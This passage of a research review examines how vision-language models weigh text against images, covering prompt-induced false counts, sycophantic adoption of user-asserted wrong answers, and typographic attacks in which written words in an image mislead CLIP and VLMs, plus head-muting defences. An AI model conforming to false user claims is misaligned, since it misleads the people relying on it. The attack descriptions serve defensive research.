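The NaturalBench results offer some support. Models score two points higher with the order "image, question, image, question" than with "question, image, question, image". The content is identical, but only the first order follows the usual training format.

Models can also learn to use an unfamiliar format. Zhang and colleagues started with a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained only on single images. At first, image echoing lowered its average score from 48.5 to 47.7. After 5,000 training steps with echoed prompts, it scored 49.7 on them, while a control model trained and tested with ordinary prompts scored 49.0. Training a model on question-first prompts in the same way would show how much of the order gap is learned.

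Reasoning before answering also narrows the gap. Gupta and Gandelsman compared the standard Qwen3-VL-8B with a version that writes out its reasoning. The gap shrank from 19.0 to 7.2 points on MMStar, but only from 6.1 to 5.0 on RealWorldQA. The reasoning comes after both the image and the question, so it can restate the question and draw on the image. However, the two versions also differed in training and in how the researchers extracted their answers, so reasoning may not explain the whole change.

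Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are consistent with this. On MMStar, the gap between its image-first and question-first accuracy was 16.8 points when Gupta and Gandelsman took the answer directly from the next-token probabilities, but 9.1 points when Zhang and colleagues let the model write before answering. The two studies also worded their prompts differently, which may account for part of the difference.

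## When the prompt contradicts the image

Suppose a photograph shows three waterlilies and a user writes, "Describe the four waterlilies in the image." If the model describes four, the prompt has overridden the image. When the image comes before the text and the model uses a causal mask, the false number cannot change the image tokens. The model may therefore still represent the true count even when it answers with the false one, in which case something must be keeping the true count out of the answer.

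### Three waterlilies described as four

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested how LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B respond to prompts that overstate the number of objects in an image. Their photographs came from CountBench, a set of images with known numbers of objects. They first asked each model to count the objects and kept only the images it counted correctly, so a wrong number in a later description does not come from an inability to count them. They then asked the model to describe the objects, with the number in the prompt raised by one to five, and recorded the first number that the answer affirmed.

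With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count, but they repeated the prompt's false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number in up to 80% or 90% of cases, and the size of the error made little difference. Models even described 59 cats in a photograph of nine, although LLaVA-OneVision repeated such extreme numbers less often than the other two.

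Rudman and colleagues link this to low visual confidence. When asked only for the count, the models gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects. From five objects on, that probability fell and the probabilities of neighbouring numbers rose. Across individual images, the correlation between these baseline probabilities and conformity was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. The highest of these correlations accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in conformity.

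Low confidence also does not explain the 59 cats, since a model unsure whether there are nine or ten should still reject 59. Conformity does not track counting accuracy either. All three models counted six objects about as accurately as three (86% to 91%), yet they conformed more readily with six. Uncertainty may make a model more likely to adopt a number from the prompt, but it does not seem to limit which numbers the model will adopt.

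### Removing the heads that pass on the false number

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers disabled them one at a time. For a head with output H(t) at token t in a sequence of T tokens, they replaced the output at every position with the average

H̄ = (1 / T) Σ H(t).

The head then adds the same vector everywhere and can no longer pass on anything specific to one token, such as the number in the prompt. The researchers scored each head by how often this mean ablation changed the false count to the true one. Ablating the top-scoring head did so in 49% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 31% in Janus-Pro. They then disabled several of the top heads together, and the table compares the result with disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers.

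| Share of answers (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (10 heads) | Qwen2-VL-7B (3 heads) | Janus-Pro-7B (10 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False count, all heads active | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| False count, random heads disabled | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| False count, top heads disabled | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| True count, all heads active | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True count, random heads disabled | 48.5 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
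| True count, top heads disabled | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

The true count could only come from the image, so the visual information must have been available all along. After ablation, between a fifth and a quarter of the answers gave neither count, and some of these contained no number.

The false number also affected other details of the description. In one case, Qwen2-VL described a picture of two wine glasses as 52 glasses in 13 rows and four columns, a made-up layout that matches the false total. With the heads disabled, it described two glasses.

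The researchers had ranked the heads on counting prompts, so a different task is a better test of what the heads do. They disabled the same heads and used prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" with a picture of a yellow one. The share of answers that followed the false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The models did not always correct the colour, since 10% to 16% of the answers named no colour when the heads were disabled.

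Disabling the heads had only small side effects. Accuracy on the plain counting question rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about one point in the others. On POPE and on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, no score moved by more than two points. The models could still repeat a sentence when it was true of the image, although Qwen2-VL's success rate fell from 100% to 96%. In Qwen2-VL, however, the intervention worked only when few heads were disabled. With three disabled, the model corrected 67% of its false counts, but with ten disabled it corrected only 3%, apparently because the additional heads are needed for ordinary text generation.

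### Early layers and a shared language model

Many of these heads are in the first layer of the language model, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL. In Janus-Pro, three of the top ten are in the first two layers. A first-layer head works on text tokens that do not yet contain information from the image, so it cannot compare the number in the prompt with the number of flowers. It more likely prepares the prompt's number for later layers.

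The ablation may therefore work because the false number no longer reaches those layers in usable form, rather than because the model weighs the two sources better. The repeated-sentence test shows that the models can still copy from a prompt, but it used object names, not numbers. Asking the ablated models to repeat the number in the prompt would show whether they can still read it.

Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2-7B. They share five of their top ten heads, including the top two, whereas two random sets of ten out of 784 heads would share 0.13 on average. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the language model. Research on text-only models makes this plausible. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes models that answer a factual question correctly but switch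 to a wrong answer once the user gives that answer as their opinion.

The overlap does not prove that the mechanism handles only text, though. Models that share a language model also have their visual retrieval heads, which read the image, in mostly the same positions. The strongest head in Janus-Pro attends mainly to image tokens, whereas LLaVA-OneVision's attends almost entirely to nearby text. The researchers also disabled the heads at every token, including the image tokens. A simple copying account therefore fits LLaVA-OneVision best.

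### The objection that the model is following an instruction

A model told to "describe the four waterlilies" may describe four simply to comply with the request. Rudman and colleagues reply that the prompt refers explicitly to the image and that the models describe objects that are not in it. This makes the answers false, but it does not show why the models give them. The results for small numbers are evidence against simple compliance, because a model that only complied would describe the requested number every time, and these models usually corrected the prompt with two to four objects.

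In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) used prompts that contain no such request. They asked five newer reasoning models questions about images and had the user assert a wrong answer. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without the assertion. When the user simply stated the wrong answer, GPT-5.4-Mini adopted it as its final answer in 79% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 31%. The average across the five models was 58%, compared with 24% when the user expressed strong conviction.

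Social pressure is evidently not the main cause. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for text-only models, which often shift towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's belief. When a source that seems reliable contradicts the user, their answers follow the source more often than the user. Models may therefore treat a claim in the prompt as evidence. This can be sensible when the model cannot check the claim, but here the image provides better evidence.

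In reasoning models, the false claim also affects the reasoning written before the answer. Islam and colleagues replaced the reasoning that followed a false claim with the model's own reasoning from a run without the claim. On mathematical problems with figures, this restored the correct answer in 79.2% of the cases where the model had adopted the user's claim. The final answer therefore depends on the written reasoning. But the restored reasoning also gives the model a correct argument in words, so the experiment does not show that the visual information had stayed intact.

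### A caption that disagrees with the picture

The request is no longer ambiguous if the question specifies whether it is about the image or the caption. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with wrong captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked either what the image showed or what the caption said. They tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, all at about 7 billion parameters.

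InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to favour the image and often reported it even when asked about the caption. Yet LLaVA-OneVision also accepted the false colour in 99% of the banana-style prompts. Whether a model favours text or image evidently depends on the form of the text, so a single test cannot establish a general preference. Qwen2.5-VL mostly reported the requested source, except on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. On these datasets, it identified the image correctly in 34.5% and 31.4% of cases, but the caption in 98%.

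Linear probes showed that the models had encoded both the image and the caption. After the early layers, one probe could identify the object in the image and another could identify the object in the caption, regardless of which one the question asked for. A third probe, trained to detect whether the two agreed, approached perfect accuracy in the last layers. The conflict was therefore detectable inside the models, but this does not mean that they used that information.

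Hua and colleagues next asked which source dominated the representations. They clustered the activations and measured how well the clusters matched the image labels and the caption labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the last layer, the requested source's score minus the other source's score had a correlation of 0.94 with answer accuracy. Activations there already largely reflect the coming answer, so the high correlation is not very surprising, and the earlier layers are more informative. On CIFAR-100, Qwen2.5-VL's activations clustered by caption even when the question was about the image, whereas on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, the clustering changed with the question.

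The researchers also multiplied the output of single heads at the last prompt token by factors between −10 and 10. Some heads, which they call promotion heads, always favour one source. Amplifying one image promotion head tenfold in Qwen2.5-VL raised its accuracy on questions about CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 47.5%, but lowered its accuracy on questions about Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. A router head instead favours whichever source the question names. Amplifying one raised accuracy on both, to 44.5% for the CIFAR-10 images and 92.3% for the Pascal VOC captions.

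### Blue bananas and learned colours

A model can also contradict the image when nothing in the prompt is false. If it is shown a blue banana and says the banana is yellow, the error comes from what it learned in training. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of conflict in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They used 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours and ten models with up to 72 billion parameters.

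The researchers used the logit lens to compare the scores of the visible colour and the usual colour at the last token, layer by layer. At the final layer, the visible colour scored higher in 58% of cases for InternVL2-8B and in up to 96% for the best models. Larger versions often did better, with InternVL2-26B reaching 87% and Qwen2-VL rising from 75% at 7B to 96% at 72B. The models thus usually favoured the colour in the image, and the researchers wanted to explain the exceptions.

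Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that in the exceptions, the models encode the colour but fail in "arbitration", the choice between visual evidence and learned expectation. A failure of perception should make the colour less clear in the model's activations when it answers wrongly. The researchers measured how far the activations for the blue banana differed from those for a yellow one, and found similar differences in successes and failures, with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20. Linear probes could also read the visual attribute almost equally well in both groups.

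However, their division into successes and failures is questionable. By the logit comparison, InternVL2-8B failed on 212 of the 493 images (43%), yet they report that its accuracy before steering was 83.6% on 293 of those images. Many of the supposed failures may therefore have produced the right answer, and the two groups would then look alike because both contained correct answers. The researchers also report that the final score gap between the two colours predicts success across models, with a correlation of 0.847. But they define success by which colour has the higher final score, so the two measures are closely related by construction.

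They then used activation patching on nine of the models, running each on the blue banana but replacing its activations at one layer with those from the yellow banana. Replacing the activations of all tokens changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only those of the image tokens changed 51% to 84%, and replacing only those of the text tokens changed at most 2%. This confirms that the answer depends on the colour in the image tokens. It is weak evidence about arbitration, because a model that receives the image tokens of a yellow banana should answer "yellow".

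Replacing only the last token almost never changed the answer, probably because later layers could still read the blue banana's image tokens. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found that probes could often decode the correct answer in the middle layers of models that answered wrongly, but that patching those layers did not change the answers. This may have a similar explanation, because the study patched only the first token, the last image token and the last text token. Information about the correct answer could still have affected the output through the other image tokens.

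Steering the models' activations improved accuracy slightly. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues either added the average difference between activations for altered and normal images, or adjusted selected features within the activations. With the best settings, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 87.4% for InternVL2-8B, from 88.4% to 91.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 86.0% to 88.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Steering worked best in early layers, well before the layers where the visible colour overtook the usual one.

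### Asking for the usual colour

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error. They showed models an image of a blue strawberry and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The second question tests learned knowledge, so the correct answer is "red", but models often answered "blue".

The researchers patched activations between the two questions while keeping the image the same, and selected the heads that transferred the choice of answer most strongly. They then set the output of these 8 to 24 heads to zero at the last token. For this test, they used only images on which a model had answered both questions correctly.

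| Model | "Usually" question, normal picture (% correct) | "Usually" question, recoloured picture (% correct) | Usual-colour answers flipped by ablation (%) | Visible-colour answers flipped by ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1 | 17.7 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.7 | 55.7 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.7 | 21.7 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 91.7 | 32.4 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
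| PaliGemma2-10B | 93.0 | 44.6 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these heads, the models mostly reported the visible colour regardless of the question. Lietzow and colleagues infer that vision is the default and that learned knowledge needs a small set of heads to override it. They found most of the same heads with other odd images, such as a snowplow clearing sand. In that smaller test, with 17 to 33 images per model, ablation flipped 38% to 59% of the knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of the visual ones.

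The method of choosing heads may exaggerate the asymmetry, because comparing two questions about one picture finds heads that respond to the question. When heads were chosen by comparing two pictures under one question, disabling them flipped up to 40.6% of the visible-colour answers. Visual answers therefore also depend on particular heads, though less consistently across models.

The heads also worked differently in different architectures. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, they shifted attention away from the image when the question asked for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the heads' attention hardly changed, but the information they collected did. A likely reason is that PaliGemma's image tokens can attend to the prompt, so the two questions may have changed how those tokens represented the strawberry.

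The results of the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, models usually report the visible colour of an altered object. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues examined the minority of cases in which models answer from learned knowledge although the question is about the picture, while Lietzow and colleagues examined cases in which models answer from the picture although the question is about knowledge. Neither result supports a general rule that language overrides vision.

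False prompts and learned knowledge may not act through the same heads. The heads that pass on a false count are concentrated in early layers, while those that supply the usual colour are mostly in the second half of the network. But the two searches could hardly have found the same heads, because Lietzow and colleagues, who looked for the colour heads, disabled heads only at the last token. That would miss an early head that acts at the word "four".

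### When the visual evidence is weak

Results on somewhat newer models suggest that conflicting text seldom overrides clear visual evidence. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave captions with a missing word to Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 models. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the text alone, a model may guess "volleyball".

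The researchers also asked each model whether soccer was being played, who was playing what, and whether the women were playing volleyball. When a model kept its wrong guess despite the image, it usually still passed the first two checks. But it rejected the false statement in the third check in only 16% to 30% of cases, compared with 53% to 61% when the image had corrected its guess. The correct answer was "yes" in the first two checks and "no" in the third, so a tendency to say "yes" could produce part of this pattern. Passing the first two checks is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the scene.

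Models that passed all three checks completed the caption correctly in 90% to 98% of cases. Accuracy was two to eight percentage points lower when the text alone strongly favoured a wrong word. Models therefore still make occasional errors even when they can answer questions about the relevant evidence. Fang and colleagues add that stronger models show less language bias in simple conflicts, and that harder images may be needed to reveal it.

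When the image is missing, training seems to matter more than size in whether a model makes up an answer. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced images with black rectangles and asked the original questions. Probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in all nine open models, yet Pixtral-12B still made up an answer in 72% of cases. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision made up answers more often than smaller ones, while the newer Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases. The probe results show only that the models registered the missing image, not that any model had a correct answer and withheld it.

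With medical images, the model may never have had the true answer available. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) paired chest X-rays with false reports and asked four models whether the image supported or contradicted the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B never answered that the image contradicted the report, although the LLaVA models often gave no valid answer.

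A probe could only weakly distinguish true reports from false ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random mismatched pair above a random matched one, was about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some of this signal may come from the wording of the reports. Eldagla and colleagues then steered InternVL2-8B along the direction that separated the two groups. "Inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but the model still never reported a contradiction. When they removed the "inconclusive" option, it reported a contradiction in at most 3% of mismatched cases, compared with 1.3% of matched ones.

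The researchers conclude that the models are uncertain, rather than concealing a contradiction they have found. The steering direction was coarse, so its failure alone does not rule out concealment. The researchers also did not test whether the models could interpret these X-rays without a report. If the models cannot, disabling the heads that copy from the prompt would not produce a correct reading, because there would be no reliable visual answer to recover.

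## When words written in the image override its content

A typographic attack misleads a model with words written in the image, and the attacker needs no access to the model. If someone sticks a note with the word "teapot" on the red cup, a vision-language model may report a teapot even though the prompt is the same.

The words of a prompt enter the language model as text tokens, but words on a note enter the vision encoder as pixels, where they can affect the patches of the cup as well as their own. The causal mask can't prevent this, because the written word may have changed the image tokens before they reach the language model. The attack also starts earlier than the copying of a false number from a prompt, which is done by heads in the language model.

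*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) showed that a short word on or near an object could change the prediction of OpenAI's CLIP. In *Read or Ignore?* (2025), Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues credit that paper with the first demonstration of this effect. The 2021 paper also described neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau learned a projection that separates written from visual concepts in CLIP's output, but this did not show which parts of the network read the words.

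### CLIP and its class token

CLIP consists of a vision encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a cup" and "a photo of a teapot", and the phrase with the highest cosine similarity is the answer. CLIP does not generate text, so it is not a VLM in the sense used here, but LLaVA and many other VLMs use its vision encoder.

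Most CLIP encoders add a class token to the patches. This extra vector starts out the same for every image, attends to the patches in every layer and ends up representing the whole image. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so a written word can change CLIP's classification only if some heads carry information about it into the class token, and researchers can look for those heads.

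How readily an encoder follows writing depends heavily on its training data. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders on 1,162 photographs of objects next to a handwritten note with an unrelated word. Each encoder had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Encoders with the same architecture (ViT-B/16) chose the object's name for between 68% and 92% of the photographs, depending on their training set. An encoder trained on one dataset scored 88.7%, while another, trained only on the images from that dataset that OpenAI's CLIP matched well with their captions, scored 71.2%. A plausible reason is that such a filter favours images in which the caption's words are legible.

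### Where the written word reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the responsible heads in five CLIP encoders ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They created a dataset called ImageNet-100-typo by printing the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photograph in ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes.

Two linear probes were trained on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written class. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually with depth. The written-class probe's accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five encoders. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes, while feed-forward steps tended to lower it.

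The probe cannot tell whether the class token contains the word's meaning or only its spelling, because each class name is always spelled the same way. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) separates the two by using pairs of words that share a meaning but look different, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. In its layer-by-layer analysis, spelling and meaning compete in the early layers.

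To find heads that attend to writing, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little writing of their own. For each head, they computed a typographic attention score,

T = Σ (attention from the class token to text patches) / (attention from the class token to all patches),

where the sum runs over the photographs. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the class token itself, 30% to the text and 10% to the rest of the picture, that photograph contributes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The probe for the written class began to improve rapidly only after the layers containing these heads.

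ViT-B's highest-scoring head, head 5 in layer 6, attended more to the image patches when a photograph contained added text. It did the same for some of the original photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. When a photograph contained no writing, the head attended more to the class token, which apparently served as an attention sink.

A high score alone is ambiguous, since the text was always at the bottom and a head that always attended there would score well too. The next step guards against this by testing each head on ImageNet-100-typo, where the text can be anywhere. The procedure starts with an empty set and goes through the heads from the highest score down:

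1. Mute the head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, along with those of the heads already in the set.
2. If accuracy on the attacked images does not improve, skip the head.
3. If accuracy on the clean images is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, stop. Otherwise, add the head to the set.
4. Stop after ten skips in a row.

The researchers call the resulting set a typographic circuit. It contains between 4.5% and 10.1% of an encoder's heads.

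### What muting the heads achieves, and what it costs

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the reading test, the encoders had to match pictures of words to a short list of candidates. The "blurred" column shows results for a simple alternative, which uses a text detector to find the writing and blurs it before the image enters the encoder.

| Encoder | Heads muted | Attacked images: original | Attacked images: heads muted | Attacked images: text blurred | Clean images: change from muting | Reading: original | Reading: heads muted |
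|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | +0.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −0.2 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −0.7 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −0.3 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Muting the heads raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 22.06 points, in ViT-G. Across the encoders, it recovered between 67% (ViT-G) and 92% (ViT-B) of the accuracy that blurring recovered, which roughly indicates how much of the problem those heads account for. Some information about the words must therefore still reach the class token by other routes.

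Reading suffered much more than object recognition. Reading accuracy fell by 12 to 31 points with the short list and by 9 to 20 with a longer one. Hufe and colleagues recommend the muted encoders only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Diagnosing skin lesions may be one such case. In a CLIP model built for this purpose, added text lowered accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and muting the typographic heads raised it to 81.4%.

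To test the causal role of these heads more finely, the researchers varied how much the heads could take from the image. They set the attention that the class token gives itself to a chosen value α and rescaled its attention to the patches:

new weight of patch t = A(t) × (1 − α) / Σ A(t),

where A(t) is the original weight and the sum runs over all patches. Suppose a head gives 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to the note and 0.2 to the cup. With α = 0.5, the patch weights are multiplied by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which leaves 0.375 for the note and 0.125 for the cup. With α = 0.9, they fall to 0.075 and 0.025, and with α = 1 the head takes nothing from the image. A higher α should therefore weaken the attack, and it did. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but it conflicts with both the equation and the reported results.)

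The note keeps three quarters of the patch attention at every value of α below 1. The method weakens everything the head collects rather than redirecting the head from the note to the cup. It works because CLIP needs little from these heads to recognize objects.

### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues' search requires labelled images and many test runs. It also ranks heads by attention alone, although a head can attend to writing but pass on something else. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what heads pass on in the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP encoders.

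They trained a sparse dictionary for each head. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, only a few of which are needed to describe any one activation. Ideally, each direction responds to one recognizable thing. Giving every head its own dictionary prevents a direction from mixing the outputs of several heads.

One of their two scores, the Clarity Score, needs no labels or added text. It is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a dictionary entry most strongly. An entry that responds to lettering gets a low score because its images may have nothing in common except writing, whereas one that responds to Siamese cats gets a high score because its images look alike. The researchers average these scores for each head and select the heads whose average is at least one standard deviation below that of their layer.

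The other score, normalized text attribution, uses images with text added at a known place. Let a(j) be the attention that the class token gives to token j, and g(j) how strongly that token's value activates a dictionary entry. The head's total contribution to the entry is b = Σ a(j) g(j). Slightly raising the attention score of token j, before the softmax, changes b at the rate

a(j) × (g(j) − b).

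A token gets a positive rate only if it activates the entry more than the weighted average does. For example, suppose the class token gives no attention to itself, and there is one patch each for the note, the cup and the background:

| Patch | Attention a | Activation g | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 × (4 − 2.75) = 0.625 |
| Cup | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 × (3 − 2.75) = 0.0625 |
| Background | 0.25 | 0 | negative, counted as 0 |

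Here b is 2.75. The text patch averages 0.625 and the other two average 0.031, so the entry's score is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.031) ≈ 0.95. A score near 1 means the entry depends almost entirely on the writing.

Liu, Ye and colleagues muted the selected heads by setting α to 1. They also tried muting a head only when its contribution to the class token was unusually large compared with its contributions on images without text. For example, if a head's contribution on those images averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, a contribution of 2.8 triggers muting and one of 2.3 does not. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five encoders. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT mainly show objects with notes, while an image-editing model added the writing in ImageNet-100-Text-D.

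| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, strong firing only | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution, strong firing only | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

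The largest single gain was 46.9 points (from 39.4% to 86.2%), with the Clarity Score in ViT-H on Disentangling. That set has fewer than 200 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 54 points. Hufe and colleagues report somewhat higher figures for Dyslexify than the table does, including 72.2% on PAINT, which would put it slightly ahead there.

Muting heads only when they fire strongly mainly helps where muting them all the time does damage. ViT-bigG loses 3.3 points on clean images when the heads chosen by the Clarity Score are always muted, but 0.4 when they are muted selectively. Selective muting is a weaker defence, because some attacks don't make the heads fire strongly enough to be muted.

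Liu, Ye and colleagues did not measure how much their defences reduced reading ability. Selective muting is unlikely to preserve it, since a street sign or a medicine label should activate the same heads as a misleading note. The clean-image column measures only object recognition, so it would not show any loss of reading ability.

In their control experiments, scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H (0.79). The text attribution score thus detects heads that respond to the look of writing, readable or not. In ViT-B, even a blank border gave a ranking that predicted reasonably well which heads mattered, so some of its "written-word" heads may simply attend to the edges of the image.

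Written words also distort the Clarity Score. When the researchers added words from a set of only five to the scoring images, the score's correlation with the heads' measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H. This happened because CLIP represents images with the same word similarly. Comparing the same images with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, avoided the problem.

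The trained dictionaries are not always necessary. When the location of the text was known, ranking heads directly by how much their output depended on it worked at least as well as the dictionary-based attribution score. Earlier in the year, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the dictionary entries with random directions, which took less than a minute per encoder. Accuracy averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 and 77.0% on ImageNet-100-Text-D, slightly higher than with trained dictionaries. The Clarity Score's rankings became much worse when the heads in a layer shared one dictionary instead of each having its own.

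### From the encoder to the full model

A full VLM could inherit its encoder's weakness, or its language model could compensate for it. Westerhoff and colleagues tested encoders and full VLMs on the same photographs. They asked the VLMs "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered the object and the written word as answers. For comparison, they also used versions of the photographs in which the words were covered with the colour of the note.

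| Model | Words covered (%) | Words visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L encoder alone | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The three LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row. On its own, that encoder chose the written word in two out of three cases, yet the 34B model was right 85% of the time. The encoder's output evidently still contains information about the object, and a stronger language model makes better use of it. The encoder alone may do worse partly because CLIP classifies with the class token, whereas LLaVA receives the patch tokens.

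Model size does not fully explain resistance to these attacks, since Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version and Llama-3.2-Vision 90B did worse than LLaVA 34B. The evidence on reading skill is mixed. The preprint of *SCAM* (2025) notes that larger LLaVA models both read better and resist attacks better, but cites a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues that found the opposite relationship between reading and resistance.

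Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted attacks better on its own, but they found no clear gain in robustness, and the model became worse overall. The vulnerability therefore may not lie entirely in the encoder. If it did, replacing or repairing the encoder should remove it.

Muting heads inside the encoder also helps much less in a full VLM. Hufe and colleagues had warned of this: Dyslexify protects only the class token, so written words can still reach the language model through the patches. Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' output to zero at every patch and tested three VLMs on 3,166 multiple-choice questions about objects. The table gives the number of correct answers.

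| Model | No added word | Added word | Added word, heads muted | Added word, heads muted on strong firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,000 | 1,605 | 1,636 | 1,653 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3,010 | 2,349 | 2,416 | 2,406 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3,019 | 2,022 | 2,019 | 2,023 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, muting the selected heads recovered about 10% of the answers lost to the attack. In Gemma 3 12B, it recovered 2% to 3%, and muting the same number of random heads worked just as well except on the most misleading words. With random directions, the earlier method produced similarly small gains, at most 1.7 points on average and almost none in InternVL3.5.

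In all three encoders, the researchers did find dictionary entries that respond to writing. One entry in InternVL3.5-8B responded to typewriter keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal. But the model's errors may not depend on the heads that contain these entries. The attack may work mainly through what the language model does with legible words, or through heads that the search missed.

### Does the question change the effect of written words?

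When the image comes before the prompt and the model uses a causal mask, an instruction to ignore the writing cannot change the image tokens. It can only affect which information later tokens draw from them, so it can work only if the image tokens still contain enough information about the object.

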